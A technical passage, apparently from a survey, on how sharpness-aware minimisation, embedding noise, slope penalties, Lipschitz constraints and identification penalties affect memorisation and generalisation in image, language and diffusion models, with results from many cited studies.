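The method breaks down if ρ is large enough to carry SAM out of the valley. For example, the loss L(w) = 1 − cos(10w) has a minimum at 0 and another at about 0.63, each with a curvature of 100. Starting from w = 0.02, a radius of 0.1 takes SAM to 0.12, where the slope is 9.3 and the update moves the weight back towards 0. A radius of 0.4 takes it to 0.42, on the far side of the ridge, where the slope is −8.7 and the update pushes the weight uphill, away from the minimum. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, note more generally that a gradient computed far away gives almost no information about the loss nearby.

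Even with an exact search for the worst nearby point, a very large radius would favour underfitting, because any weights that fit the data closely have a high loss somewhere in their neighbourhood. Foret and colleagues tried radii from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that 0.05 worked well as a default. They motivate SAM with a bound on the loss on new data. With high probability, this loss is at most the worst nearby training loss plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². A larger radius ρ reduces that term but raises the worst nearby loss. Because the bound also depends on the weight norm, they combine SAM with a penalty on the squared norm.

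### Accuracy and memorisation in image classifiers

Foret and colleagues compared SAM with standard training on many image tasks. They allowed standard training twice as many passes through the data because SAM needs about twice the computation per pass. SAM reduced the test error of one large network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. Going from 200 to 400 passes on ImageNet raised the error of a 101-layer network from 20.9% to 22.3% with standard training, but lowered it from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM.

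Their test with false labels bears more directly on memorisation. They randomly changed a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images:

| Labels changed | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 93.4% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 90.5% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 77.9% |

These figures suggest that SAM-trained networks memorise far fewer false labels. The evidence is indirect, because the figures measure accuracy on new images rather than the share of false labels each network reproduced.

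The results also depend on how many examples share one perturbation. When several processors train a network together, each can compute its own ε̂ from its part of the batch, and smaller parts generally gave better accuracy. A possible reason is that a perturbation computed from a few examples targets the weights those examples rely on. These individual effects largely cancel in a gradient averaged over thousands of examples.

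Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, measured memorisation directly and found more of it with SAM. They first used membership inference, an attack that tries to tell from a network's outputs whether an example was in its training set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, SAM raised test accuracy from 80.3% to 81.6%, but it also raised the accuracy of an attack based only on the network's confidence from 77.2% to 79.1%. A stronger attack compares the network with others trained on different halves of the data. When set to wrongly flag one in a thousand images from outside the training set, it identified 27% of the training images with standard training and 31% with SAM. Results on shopping and medical data were similar, with a few exceptions.

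An attack can succeed for reasons other than memorisation, so the researchers also computed Feldman's memorisation scores, which compare networks trained with and without a given example. With SAM, fewer CIFAR-100 images had scores near zero and more had scores in the middle of the range. The tiger images that SAM-trained networks memorised more were clear but unusual, such as head close-ups and tigers in water. SAM's gains in test accuracy also came mostly from unusual test images.

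Kim, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a network that relies on one common feature, such as the yellow fur of most tigers, needs large weights for it, which make the loss sharp. SAM discourages this, so the network makes more use of features that only a few training images share. The scores for standard training came from an earlier public dataset, so other differences in training could have contributed to the result. The finding is still compatible with the false-label results, because a network can resist false labels and yet memorise more of its unusual, correctly labelled examples. Better accuracy on new images is therefore not evidence that a network has memorised less.

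### Variants that repair particular defects

SAM's fixed radius makes it sensitive to the scale of the weights. In the background section's example, a network that computes a × b × x, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function but very different sharpness. Moving the weights by 0.05 in the steepest direction raises the loss by about 0.0025 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) lets each weight move in proportion to its size. If both weights grow by 5%, the product becomes 1.1025 in either case, so the two settings count as equally sharp. Fisher SAM has the same aim but measures distance by how much the network's predictions change.

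Other variants need less computation. S²-SAM computes ε̂ from the previous step's gradient, so each step needs only one new gradient. MomentumSAM uses the running average of past gradients that many optimisers already keep. Reusing old gradients makes the perturbation slightly out of date. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested S²-SAM in fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset) and found that it did worse than the two-gradient versions.

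Cheng and colleagues' method, SL-SAM, perturbs and updates only some of the layers at each step. Layers with large gradients are more likely to be chosen, but any layer can be. Always choosing the layers with the largest gradients left 137 of 200 layers untouched for a whole pass through the data, and training failed. On RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, the average score over eight tasks was 86.04 with the AdamW optimiser, 86.92 with SAM and 86.78 with SL-SAM. SL-SAM computed gradients for only 22% of the weights in each of its two gradient computations, or 44% over both.

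SL-SAM saves less time than you might expect from these percentages, because the network still has to process every example twice. On one of the larger tasks, it took 26% less time than SAM and used 20% less memory. For an image model, a pass through the data took 119 seconds with AdamW, 231 with SAM and 198 with SL-SAM.

Chen and Zhou address the inaccurate perturbation. They argue that SAM works because g₁ points more directly towards the highest nearby loss than g₀ does, so stepping against g₁ escapes it better. But g₁ only roughly matches that direction, and how closely it does so varies during training. Taking more uphill steps before computing the final gradient doesn't reliably help, because the path can curve and the gradient at its end may point the wrong way when applied at the starting point. On CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy fell from 80.93% with one uphill step to 80.65% with four.

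XSAM measures the loss at 20 to 40 points around the current weights, in the plane that contains the uphill move and the final gradient, and steps away from the worst one. The best direction in that plane changes slowly, so one search per pass through the data is enough, and training takes only about 1% longer than with SAM. With one uphill step, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.55% with standard training, 80.93% with SAM and 81.24% with XSAM, so searching more accurately for the worst nearby loss added much less than SAM itself did. On ImageNet, XSAM improved on SAM by 0.18 percentage points.

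### Averaging weights and raising the learning rate

Weight averaging needs no extra gradients. Late in training, the computer keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final model. If a weight jumps between −0.1 and 0.1 on either side of a minimum, its average is close to 0. When a model with many weights is trained at a fairly high learning rate, the weights tend to move around the edge of a low-loss region, and their average lies nearer its centre. Foret and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which averaging led to flatter solutions that could also generalise better. The averaged weights have to come from the same low-loss region, since the midpoint between two separate regions may have a high loss. Averaging produces a single model, unlike the groups of language models in the previous section.

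A large learning rate also limits sharpness, because it lowers the curvature limit of 2/η from the background section. The limit is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.001. Training tends to increase the largest Hessian eigenvalue until it hovers around this limit, a pattern known as the edge of stability (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*). Most training schedules anneal the learning rate, meaning they lower it towards the end, which raises the limit and lets the weights settle into sharper regions.

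### How architecture smooths the landscape

The design of a network also affects how sharply the loss changes when the weights change. In a plain chain of layers, each layer multiplies what it receives, so halving one layer's weights can halve the final output. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only computes a correction. If each layer adds 5% to its input, halving one layer's weights reduces its factor from 1.05 to 1.025, which lowers the final output by only 2.4%. Foret and colleagues' picture of a sharp minimum comes from a 56-layer network without residual connections. Training the same network with SAM gave a visibly wider minimum, so the optimiser can partly make up for the architecture.

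If all the weights that feed into a batch-normalised layer double, the layer rescales its values and the output stays the same, so the loss is flat in that direction. Normalisation makes sharpness harder to interpret, because doubling those weights divides their curvature by four without changing what the network computes. Foret and colleagues therefore switched batch normalisation off when they compared Hessians. The largest eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

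### Why plain SAM fails in language-model pretraining

SAM's success with images did not carry over to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on C4, a large collection of web text. SAM usually gave a higher loss than AdamW on new text, despite using twice the computation.

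Their explanation starts from the logits, the scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. The gradient of the loss on a token is a product of two factors:

∇L = Jᵀ(p − y)

J describes how the logits change with the weights. The vector p contains the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. For a small radius, SAM acts roughly like adding the penalty ρ‖∇L‖ to the loss, and training can reduce that penalty in two ways.

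One way to flatten the loss landscape is to change J so that the logits depend more smoothly on the weights, which Singh and colleagues call the functional path. The other, the logit path, is to change the probabilities. In a choice between two tokens, the probabilities' contribution to the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, even if the model gives that 99% to the wrong token. A model can therefore flatten the loss landscape just by becoming overconfident, and Singh and colleagues call this spurious.

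They measured how much each path contributed to the penalty's gradient. In image transformers, the two contributions soon became similar in size. In language models, the logit path accounted for nearly all of the gradient after the first few steps. The two contributions also tended to oppose each other, so they partly cancelled out. Because the models were trained with AdamW, these measurements show where SAM would push a language model, but not whether SAM-trained models end up overconfident.

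Singh and colleagues' remedy, Functional-SAM, changes one factor in the update:

- SAM uses J(w + ε̂)ᵀ (p(w + ε̂) − y).
- Functional-SAM uses J(w + ε̂)ᵀ (p(w) − y).

Functional-SAM still computes J at the shifted weights, but uses the prediction errors from the original weights. This removes most of the logit path and takes the same amount of compute as SAM. The researchers also tried preconditioning, which rescales ε̂ with the same statistics that AdamW uses to rescale its steps. Without it, SAM and AdamW measure distance differently. In a test model with 2 million weights, the loss was 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.88 with Functional-SAM and 3.86 with preconditioned Functional-SAM.

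They then trained larger models on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making good use of computation, with these losses on new text:

| Weights, excluding embeddings | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
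| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | failed | failed | 2.61 |

The failed runs broke down with numerical errors. In a shorter experiment that trained each model on 1.3 billion tokens, gradually increasing the radius prevented these errors. SAM then matched AdamW's loss of 3.08 at the largest model size, while preconditioned Functional-SAM reached 3.05.

Functional-SAM consistently reaches a lower loss than AdamW, but the difference shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02 as the models grow. A reduction of 0.02 means the model gives the right token about 2% more probability, on a geometric average. Both methods were trained for the same number of steps, so Functional-SAM used twice the computation. The largest AdamW model's loss fell from 3.08 to 2.63 when its training text increased from 1.3 billion to about 24 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per doubling. If more text is available, using the extra computation to train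 longer with AdamW would probably help more.

Different measures of sharpness can also rank the finished models differently. At 23.9 million weights, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 10.6 with AdamW, 2.7 with SAM and 6.2 with preconditioned Functional-SAM. SAM's solution was the flattest by this measure but had the worst loss. Functional-SAM's solution was the flattest by the Hessian trace, which was about 2,700, compared with 3,300 for SAM and 4,900 for AdamW.

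Singh and colleagues did not measure memorisation. They never trained their models on the same batch twice, so the lower loss is very unlikely to come from less overfitting to repeated text. They expect larger gains when some of the training text is repeated, but did not test this.

### Flatter models forget less

A flat solution may be useful even if it doesn't improve the pretrained model itself. Developers usually change a model's weights after pretraining, and these changes can damage what it has learned. Watts and colleagues estimate the damage from a fine-tuning change Δ as

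rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the change. If the weights move a distance of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 when κ is 100 and by 0.1 when κ is 20.

To test this, they pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using AdamW or SAM with a radius of 0.05. They tuned the learning rate for AdamW and used the same value with SAM. They then fine-tuned the models on code, mathematics, instructions or music, and compared how much the models forgot at equal fine-tuning loss, so that a model could not appear to forget less just because it had learned less.

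The largest difference between AdamW and SAM was in a 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning it on code raised its loss on ordinary text by about 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and 0.1 after SAM, 80% less. SAM's advantage grew with more pretraining, which made the AdamW models increasingly fragile. The advantage was smallest for the instruction data, which probably resembled the pretraining text most. SAM's models had a similar or slightly higher loss before fine-tuning. Their advantage remained when the researchers compared models with equal pretraining loss, which suggests that slower learning doesn't explain it.

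Changing the learning rate had similar effects without the second gradient that SAM requires. Forgetting fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose, even at ten times the rate that gave the best pretrained model. Shortening the annealing phase also helped. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but annealing over the last 5% gave the model that forgot least. Using SAM only while annealing over the last 10% of training kept much of its benefit and increased computation by about 10%, instead of doubling it.

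This made a larger test practical. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that its developers had pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. The average score on ten standard tests was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM. After fine-tuning, the SAM version had lost 31% less of its score than the AdamW version on one set of mathematics problems, 22% less on another, and 35% less on instructions. Watts and colleagues include the music data among the improvements in their results section but report no improvement on it in their conclusion.

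The researchers also compressed both models by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The AdamW model's average score across ten tests fell to 38.9, and the SAM model's fell to 40.6. If both drops are measured from the AdamW model's score before compression, the SAM model's is 40% smaller. About four-fifths of the difference comes from one test of school mathematics, on which the compressed AdamW model scored 21.6 and the compressed SAM model 35.2. On the other nine tests, SAM's average advantage was only 0.4 points.

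These results don't contradict Singh and colleagues. Fine-tuning and rounding both change the weights, and the loss rises more slowly when the landscape is flatter. Watts and colleagues found that SAM did reduce curvature in the directions that fine-tuning took. A model could benefit from this even if its flatness came partly from overconfidence.

Forgetting less is also different from memorising less. Watts and colleagues tracked overall loss and test scores but did not check whether the models could recite training passages. The stability that protects general abilities during fine-tuning could protect memorised passages too.

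Their experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to this stage, with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. The concern is that this training concentrates the model's probability on a narrow range of answers. The paper analyses a single update and finds that SAM changes how quickly the gap in confidence between answers grows, by an amount proportional to the radius.

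## Adding noise and smoothness to embeddings and inputs

While weight decay and SAM act on a network's weights, other methods add random noise to inputs or embeddings during training, or penalise outputs that change quickly when the input changes. If a memorising rule depends on a tiny detail of each example, noise should blur that detail and make the rule fail, but only if the noise is larger than the detail.

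### Noise as a smoothness penalty

Suppose that training adds a fresh random vector ε to an embedding x each time the network processes an example. Each coordinate of ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². For small ε, the loss is approximately

L(x + ε) ≈ L(x) + ε·∇L(x) + ½ εᵀHₓε

where Hₓ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the embedding, with the weights held fixed. Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because each coordinate of ε is positive as often as it is negative. In the last term, products of two different coordinates also average to zero, and each squared coordinate averages to σ². This leaves

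average loss ≈ L(x) + ½σ² tr(Hₓ)

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Training with noise is therefore close to training without noise plus a penalty on curvature. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) gives the same expansion and credits it to Christopher Bishop's work of 1995. Bishop showed that noise on the data acts as Tikhonov regularisation, according to *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020). Tikhonov regularisation is a family of penalties that favour small or smooth solutions.

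With squared error, L = ½(f(x) − y)², the penalty simplifies to ½σ²‖∇ₓf‖² on examples that the network fits exactly, so it depends only on the slope of the output. At σ = 0.01, a slope of 10 adds 0.005 to the loss and a slope of 100 adds 0.5.

With cross-entropy loss, a network can shrink the penalty just by becoming more confident, as it can with SAM's penalty in language models. For a ReLU network choosing between two answers, the trace is p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the difference between the two scores, where p is the probability the network gives to one of the answers. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1.

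*On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) points out that the approximation requires small noise. The spike is an example of a case where the noise is larger than the feature it is meant to smooth.

### What noise does to the two kinds of lookup

The hand-built spike extends 0.0005 to either side of its example and has a slope of 2,000. Noise of σ = 0.0001 mostly stays within the spike, and the formula correctly gives an average loss of 0.02. At σ = 0.01 the formula gives 200, but the true average is only about 0.49, because the noise almost always moves the example off the spike, where the loss is 0.5, the same as without a spike.

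The noisy example lands on the spike, which is 0.001 wide, only about 4% of the time. Even then it usually lands on one of the slopes, so on average the spike supplies only 2% of the correction it was built for. A taller spike barely helps. Even the best height, 1.5 times the original, lowers the average loss by only 3% compared with having no spike. Gradient descent is therefore only weakly driven to build or keep a spike, and even mild weight decay could outweigh the benefit.

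The lookup with one neuron per example responds very differently to noise. For embeddings of length 1 in 128 dimensions, noise with a total length of 0.5 adds about 0.044 per coordinate, over four times as much as the spike received. Each neuron responds only to the overlap with its stored embedding, and the noise changes that overlap by about 0.044 because most of the noise points in other directions.

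In the sturdier version of this lookup, with a threshold of 0.7, a stored label of 1 is still returned until the overlap drops from 1 to 0.85. A random drop that large is 3.4 standard deviations and happens about once in 3,000 tries. A typical example overlaps with no other by more than about 0.3, so the cut-off could be lowered to 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1. The margin would then be 0.35, or eight standard deviations, and errors would practically never occur.

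Noise can therefore remove memorising rules that identify an example by a feature smaller than the noise, such as a slight difference along one direction. It does not remove rules that identify an example by its whole embedding. Stronger noise would disrupt those too, but it would also destroy information that the general rule needs. In modular addition, for example, noise that makes the embedding of 50 look like that of 51 stops a network from adding as well as from memorising.

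Training can also weaken fixed-size noise by enlarging the embeddings. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that multiply it leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the noise relative to the embeddings. Limiting the size of the embeddings prevents this.

### Random noise in fine-tuning

The best-known use of embedding noise in language models is NEFTune, which Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, applied to instruction fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to answer requests. For a text of L tokens with embeddings of d numbers each, it trains on

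x_new = x + (α / √(Ld)) u

where every entry of u is a random number between −1 and 1, and α is usually 5, 10 or 15. Such an entry has variance 1/3, so the smoothness penalty from above applies with σ² = α²/(3Ld). LLaMA-2-7B, one of the models they used, has d = 4,096. With 512 tokens and α = 5, σ is about 0.002 per coordinate. Shorter texts receive more noise per token.

Adding noise while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, raised the share of its answers that GPT-4 rated above those of an older OpenAI model from 29.8% to 64.7%. The average across four training sets rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

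Jain and colleagues suspected that the noise reduces overfitting to the exact wording and format of the training answers. With the noise switched off, the noise-trained model had a clearly higher loss on the Alpaca training set than the model trained without noise. Its loss on a different instruction set was slightly lower. When both models answered the training prompts, the noise-trained model's answers shared fewer word sequences with the training answers.

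This is a partial measure of memorisation, and answer length complicates it. A longer answer shares a smaller part of its text with a short training answer, even if the model has memorised just as much. On new prompts, the noise-trained model wrote 1,062 characters on average and the ordinary one 375, while the training answers averaged 270. Length alone does not explain the higher preference scores. In an earlier LLaMA model, forcing the ordinary version to write about 1,100 characters raised its score only from 32.4% to 38.6%, compared with 62.0% for the noise-trained version.

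Jain and colleagues also added noise to 5,200 Alpaca samples and looked up which token's embedding was closest to each noisy one. Up to α = 15, it was always the original token. This suggests that the noise left the words of a prompt identifiable, so the model could still use a memorised rule that recognises a prompt by its words. Jain and colleagues say that they don't have a conclusive explanation for NEFTune's success.

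Later tests found smaller and less consistent gains. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned three models on 1,000 long, polished answers, with and without NEFTune. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, no noise | AlpacaEval 2.0, NEFTune | MT-Bench, no noise | MT-Bench, NEFTune |
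|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.00 | 7.88 | 4.18 | 4.28 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.44 | 8.76 | 6.09 | 5.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.74 | 11.94 | 6.00 | 6.18 |

The benefit also seems to depend on the amount of data. In the *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), human evaluators preferred the noise-trained version of a 7-billion-weight model 55% of the time, but only 48% when training used the full set of 4 million samples. We would expect a method that reduces overfitting to help less on a larger dataset, where there is less overfitting to reduce. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds noise to selected layers instead, and reports gains that vary with the task, the model and the choice of layers. All three of these later tests rely on benchmark scores or human preferences, which cannot show whether the models memorised less.

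### Adversarial noise

Random noise rarely points in the direction that harms the network most. Adversarial methods look for that direction, as SAM does, but they move the embeddings instead of the weights. FreeLB, from 2019, starts with a small random shift δ of the embeddings and improves it with a gradient step:

δ_new = δ + s g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shifted embeddings and s is the size of the step. The network then trains on the shifted example with the original label. SMART, a related method, compares the network's outputs with each other instead of with the label. It adds the penalty

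λ max D(f(x + δ), f(x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where D measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, r limits the size of the shift and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adversarial shifts do far more damage than random ones of the same length. In the 128-dimensional lookup, a shift of length 0.5 directly against a stored embedding lowers the overlap by 0.5, while random noise of that length raises or lowers it by about 0.044. The adversarial shift would make the lookup with a threshold of 0.7 fail. But a lookup that always picks the nearest stored example withstands any shift of up to about 0.55, which is half the distance to the closest example with another label. Adversarial training can therefore force a network to memorise with wider margins without stopping it from memorising.

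Jain and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on an earlier LLaMA model, with ChatGPT as the judge. The model scored 62.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. They did not compare how much the FreeLB model had memorised.

### Penalising the slope directly

Instead of adding noise, training can include the slope in the loss:

L + λ‖∇ₓf‖²

For a network with several outputs, the penalty is the sum of the squares of all the slopes, which form a matrix called the Jacobian. With squared error and λ = ½σ², this matches the noise penalty on examples that the network fits exactly. Adding noise also tests points around each example, so it can detect a nearby spike that the slope at the example may miss.

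Slope penalties would be a good defence if memorising always made networks steep. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) measured how slope changes with network width in image classifiers trained with up to 20% of the labels randomised and no weight decay or other explicit regularisation. For each network, they measured the steepest slope at every training image and took the root mean square.

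The slope grew with width until the network was just large enough to fit every training label, including the false ones. In wider networks the slope fell, and the test error followed the same double-descent curve. The trace of the weight Hessian peaked near the same width, which is consistent with the link Ma and Ying described between the two kinds of smoothness. Gamba and colleagues found a similar pattern of slopes on random inputs that look nothing like the training images.

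In an earlier study, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) altered each training image in steps of increasing strength, for instance by changing its colours, and measured how quickly the loss changed. In networks only just large enough to fit the data, the loss was steep around both correctly and falsely labelled images, and steepest around the falsely labelled ones. Large networks confidently predicted the false label over a wide region around each falsely labelled image.

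This contradicts the idea that a network learns a general rule with a narrow spike at each exception, at least for these classifiers. It agrees with the theory of lookups, in which a network with plenty of neurons can memorise random labels smoothly. A slope penalty may therefore do little against memorisation in the largest networks, but neither study tests this directly, because both measured smoothness in networks trained without a penalty on it. Smoothness doesn't guarantee generalisation either, since an untrained network with small weights is very smooth but can't yet do its task.

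### Transformers with a guaranteed maximum slope

A Lipschitz bound limits the slope everywhere, including at inputs that training never visits. A function f has Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all x₁ and x₂

A bound of 10 on the slope rules out the spike, whose slope is 2,000, but allows the lookup with one neuron per example, whose slope is about 3 when the threshold is 0.7. The bound also means little unless the size of the outputs is fixed, because dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 makes its slope a thousand times smaller without changing which answer scores highest.

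Standard transformers have no such bound, because the slope of their attention layers can grow without limit as the inputs grow (*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists several attempts to replace these layers). Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture and limited the weights throughout training. They scaled down the attention scores more strongly than usual and replaced each residual connection by a weighted average:

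x_new = ((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

where N is the number of layers. They also capped the size of each embedding and the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input.

Weight decay can enforce such a cap by itself if the optimiser takes steps of limited size. With Muon, a recent optimiser, no step adds more than the learning rate η to the spectral norm. Growth stops when weight decay removes as much as a step can add:

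norm = (1 − ηλ) × norm + η

This gives a maximum norm of 1/λ, so a weight decay of λ = 0.1 keeps it at or below 10. The spectral norm of AdamW's steps has no such limit.

Newhouse and colleagues found that a transformer with 145 million weights and a smoothness bound of 10 predicted the next token of web text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. They matched the unconstrained model only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. The bound is this large because it multiplies the worst cases of successive layers, though no single input is likely to reach them all. That model's largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model, so it was probably far smoother in practice than the bound implies.

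The constraint improved robustness in a small image classifier. Two networks each classified 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the one with a bound of 15 kept more of its accuracy than the one with a bound of about 7,600 when the researchers altered the images to mislead them. The researchers reported accuracy and robustness but not memorisation.

### Measuring and penalising identification itself

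Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) target identifiers directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They give every training image a fixed random label in addition to its real one. A small extra output layer (a head) tries to predict the random label from the network's internal features. Only the head learns from its errors, so the measurement doesn't affect the rest of the network. As in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments, the head can succeed only by telling individual images apart.

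They tested this on a 12-layer image transformer trained on ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of them correctly, although the network had learned only from the real labels. The head failed on features from an untrained network. It also scored almost zero on features from the first layer and much better on later ones. The first layer contains plenty of information about each image, so the head measures how easily a single layer can read out an image's identity, not whether the network uses that identity to choose a class.

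The same head can serve as a penalty. If p is the probability that the head gives to the right random label, the rest of the network receives the extra loss

−λ log(1 − p)

which is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The head keeps learning to identify images while the network learns features that make this harder.

On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the head's accuracy to the level of guessing and raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. When Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels on every pass, so that the network could not learn them, the penalty brought no gain. The improvement therefore came from suppressing identification, not from a side effect of the extra loss. The penalty helped much more when some of the real labels were wrong.

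On CIFAR-100, the penalty also suppressed identification, but even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. The same happened with a different kind of network, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture. When the researchers trained on smaller parts of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, even though the networks memorised more. They suggest that images in a class with few examples may share accidental features, such as a similar background, and that a network that cannot use individual examples then has to rely on those features. In a version of ImageNet where some classes have very few images, the network with the penalty could no longer recognise the rare classes.

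With the penalty on the last layer only, the heads on layers 2 to 6 became better at identifying images, so a low identification score in the last layer is weak evidence that the whole network has stopped memorising. Penalising all 12 layers prevented this shift to earlier layers, but test accuracy no longer improved.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, learn entirely from noisy inputs, yet their training objective rewards perfect memorisation. During training, the computer adds noise to an image and the model learns to estimate the original. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

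With a finite training set, the best possible estimate can be written down exactly. Leaving out some rescaling, a noisy image is x = xᵢ + noise, where xᵢ is a training image and the noise has standard deviation s per pixel. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of all the training images, with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / (2s²))

Suppose two single-pixel training images have values 0 and 1, and the noisy input is 0.4. If s = 1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, so the best estimate is 0.48. If s = 0.1, the first image gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the best estimate is almost 0. A model that follows this optimal rule moves towards one training image as it removes the noise, and finally reproduces it. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues note that only a training set that grows exponentially with the number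 of pixels would prevent this.

The optimal rule is also a lookup, and it is steep at low noise. Halfway between the two pixels, its slope is 1/(4s²), which is 25 at s = 0.1 and 2,500 at s = 0.01. Networks tend to learn smooth functions before steep ones, so they first learn a smoother rule that can produce new images.

Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long this stage lasts. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and generated 10,000 images at various points in training. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In a network with 4 million weights, two times stood out:

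- The generated images reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images n.
- Memorised images began to appear after about 300n steps.

With 1,024 training images, memorisation therefore starts at around step 300,000, and with 8,192 it starts at around step 2.5 million. Stopping training after the network has learned to generate well but before it starts to memorise gives good new images without copies. By these figures, the two times coincide at about 330 training images, and with fewer the network starts to copy before it generates well.

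Bonnaire and colleagues ruled out less frequent repetition of each image in larger training sets as the cause of the delay. They used the whole training set at every step, so each image appeared equally often regardless of n, but the start of memorisation was still delayed in proportion to n. Wider networks reached both stages sooner by the same factor, so the ratio between the two times did not change.

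A simplified model explains the two times. Its first layer has fixed random weights and only the second layer learns. The error therefore splits into independent parts that each shrink as e^(−λτ), where τ is training time and λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the data. A part with λ = 1 shrinks to 37% of its size by time 1, while one with λ = 0.001 takes until time 1,000 to shrink as much. When the model has many more weights than examples, the eigenvalues form separate groups. The large ones correspond to the general shape of the data and do not depend on n. Smaller ones correspond to details of the particular training set, and the time needed to learn these details grows in proportion to n.

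If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot represent the steep optimal rule, and it does not memorise however long it is trained. With a smaller dataset, only stopping training early prevents memorisation. The step counts depend on the optimiser. Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent for the faces. In their tests on artificial data, Adam, which most diffusion models use, reached both stages in far fewer steps.

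## Whether flatness separates memorising rules from general ones

SAM and related methods are based on the idea that memorising rules are sharp and general rules are flat. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether this is true, partly because they measure sharpness differently. Some test whether a network has to be flat to generalise, while others test whether making it flat is enough.

### Changing the sharpness without changing the function

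In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a basic objection to most measures of flatness. Multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). But the curvature for the first layer's weights falls by a factor of α², and the curvature for the second layer's weights rises by the same factor. In a two-layer network, this can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue of almost any solution arbitrarily large without affecting how well the network generalises.

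Some researchers instead define flatness as the volume of the connected region around a solution in which the loss stays low. But repeated rescaling carries a small low-loss region to infinitely many new places, all joined together, so the volume is infinite for every solution and can't be used to distinguish between them.

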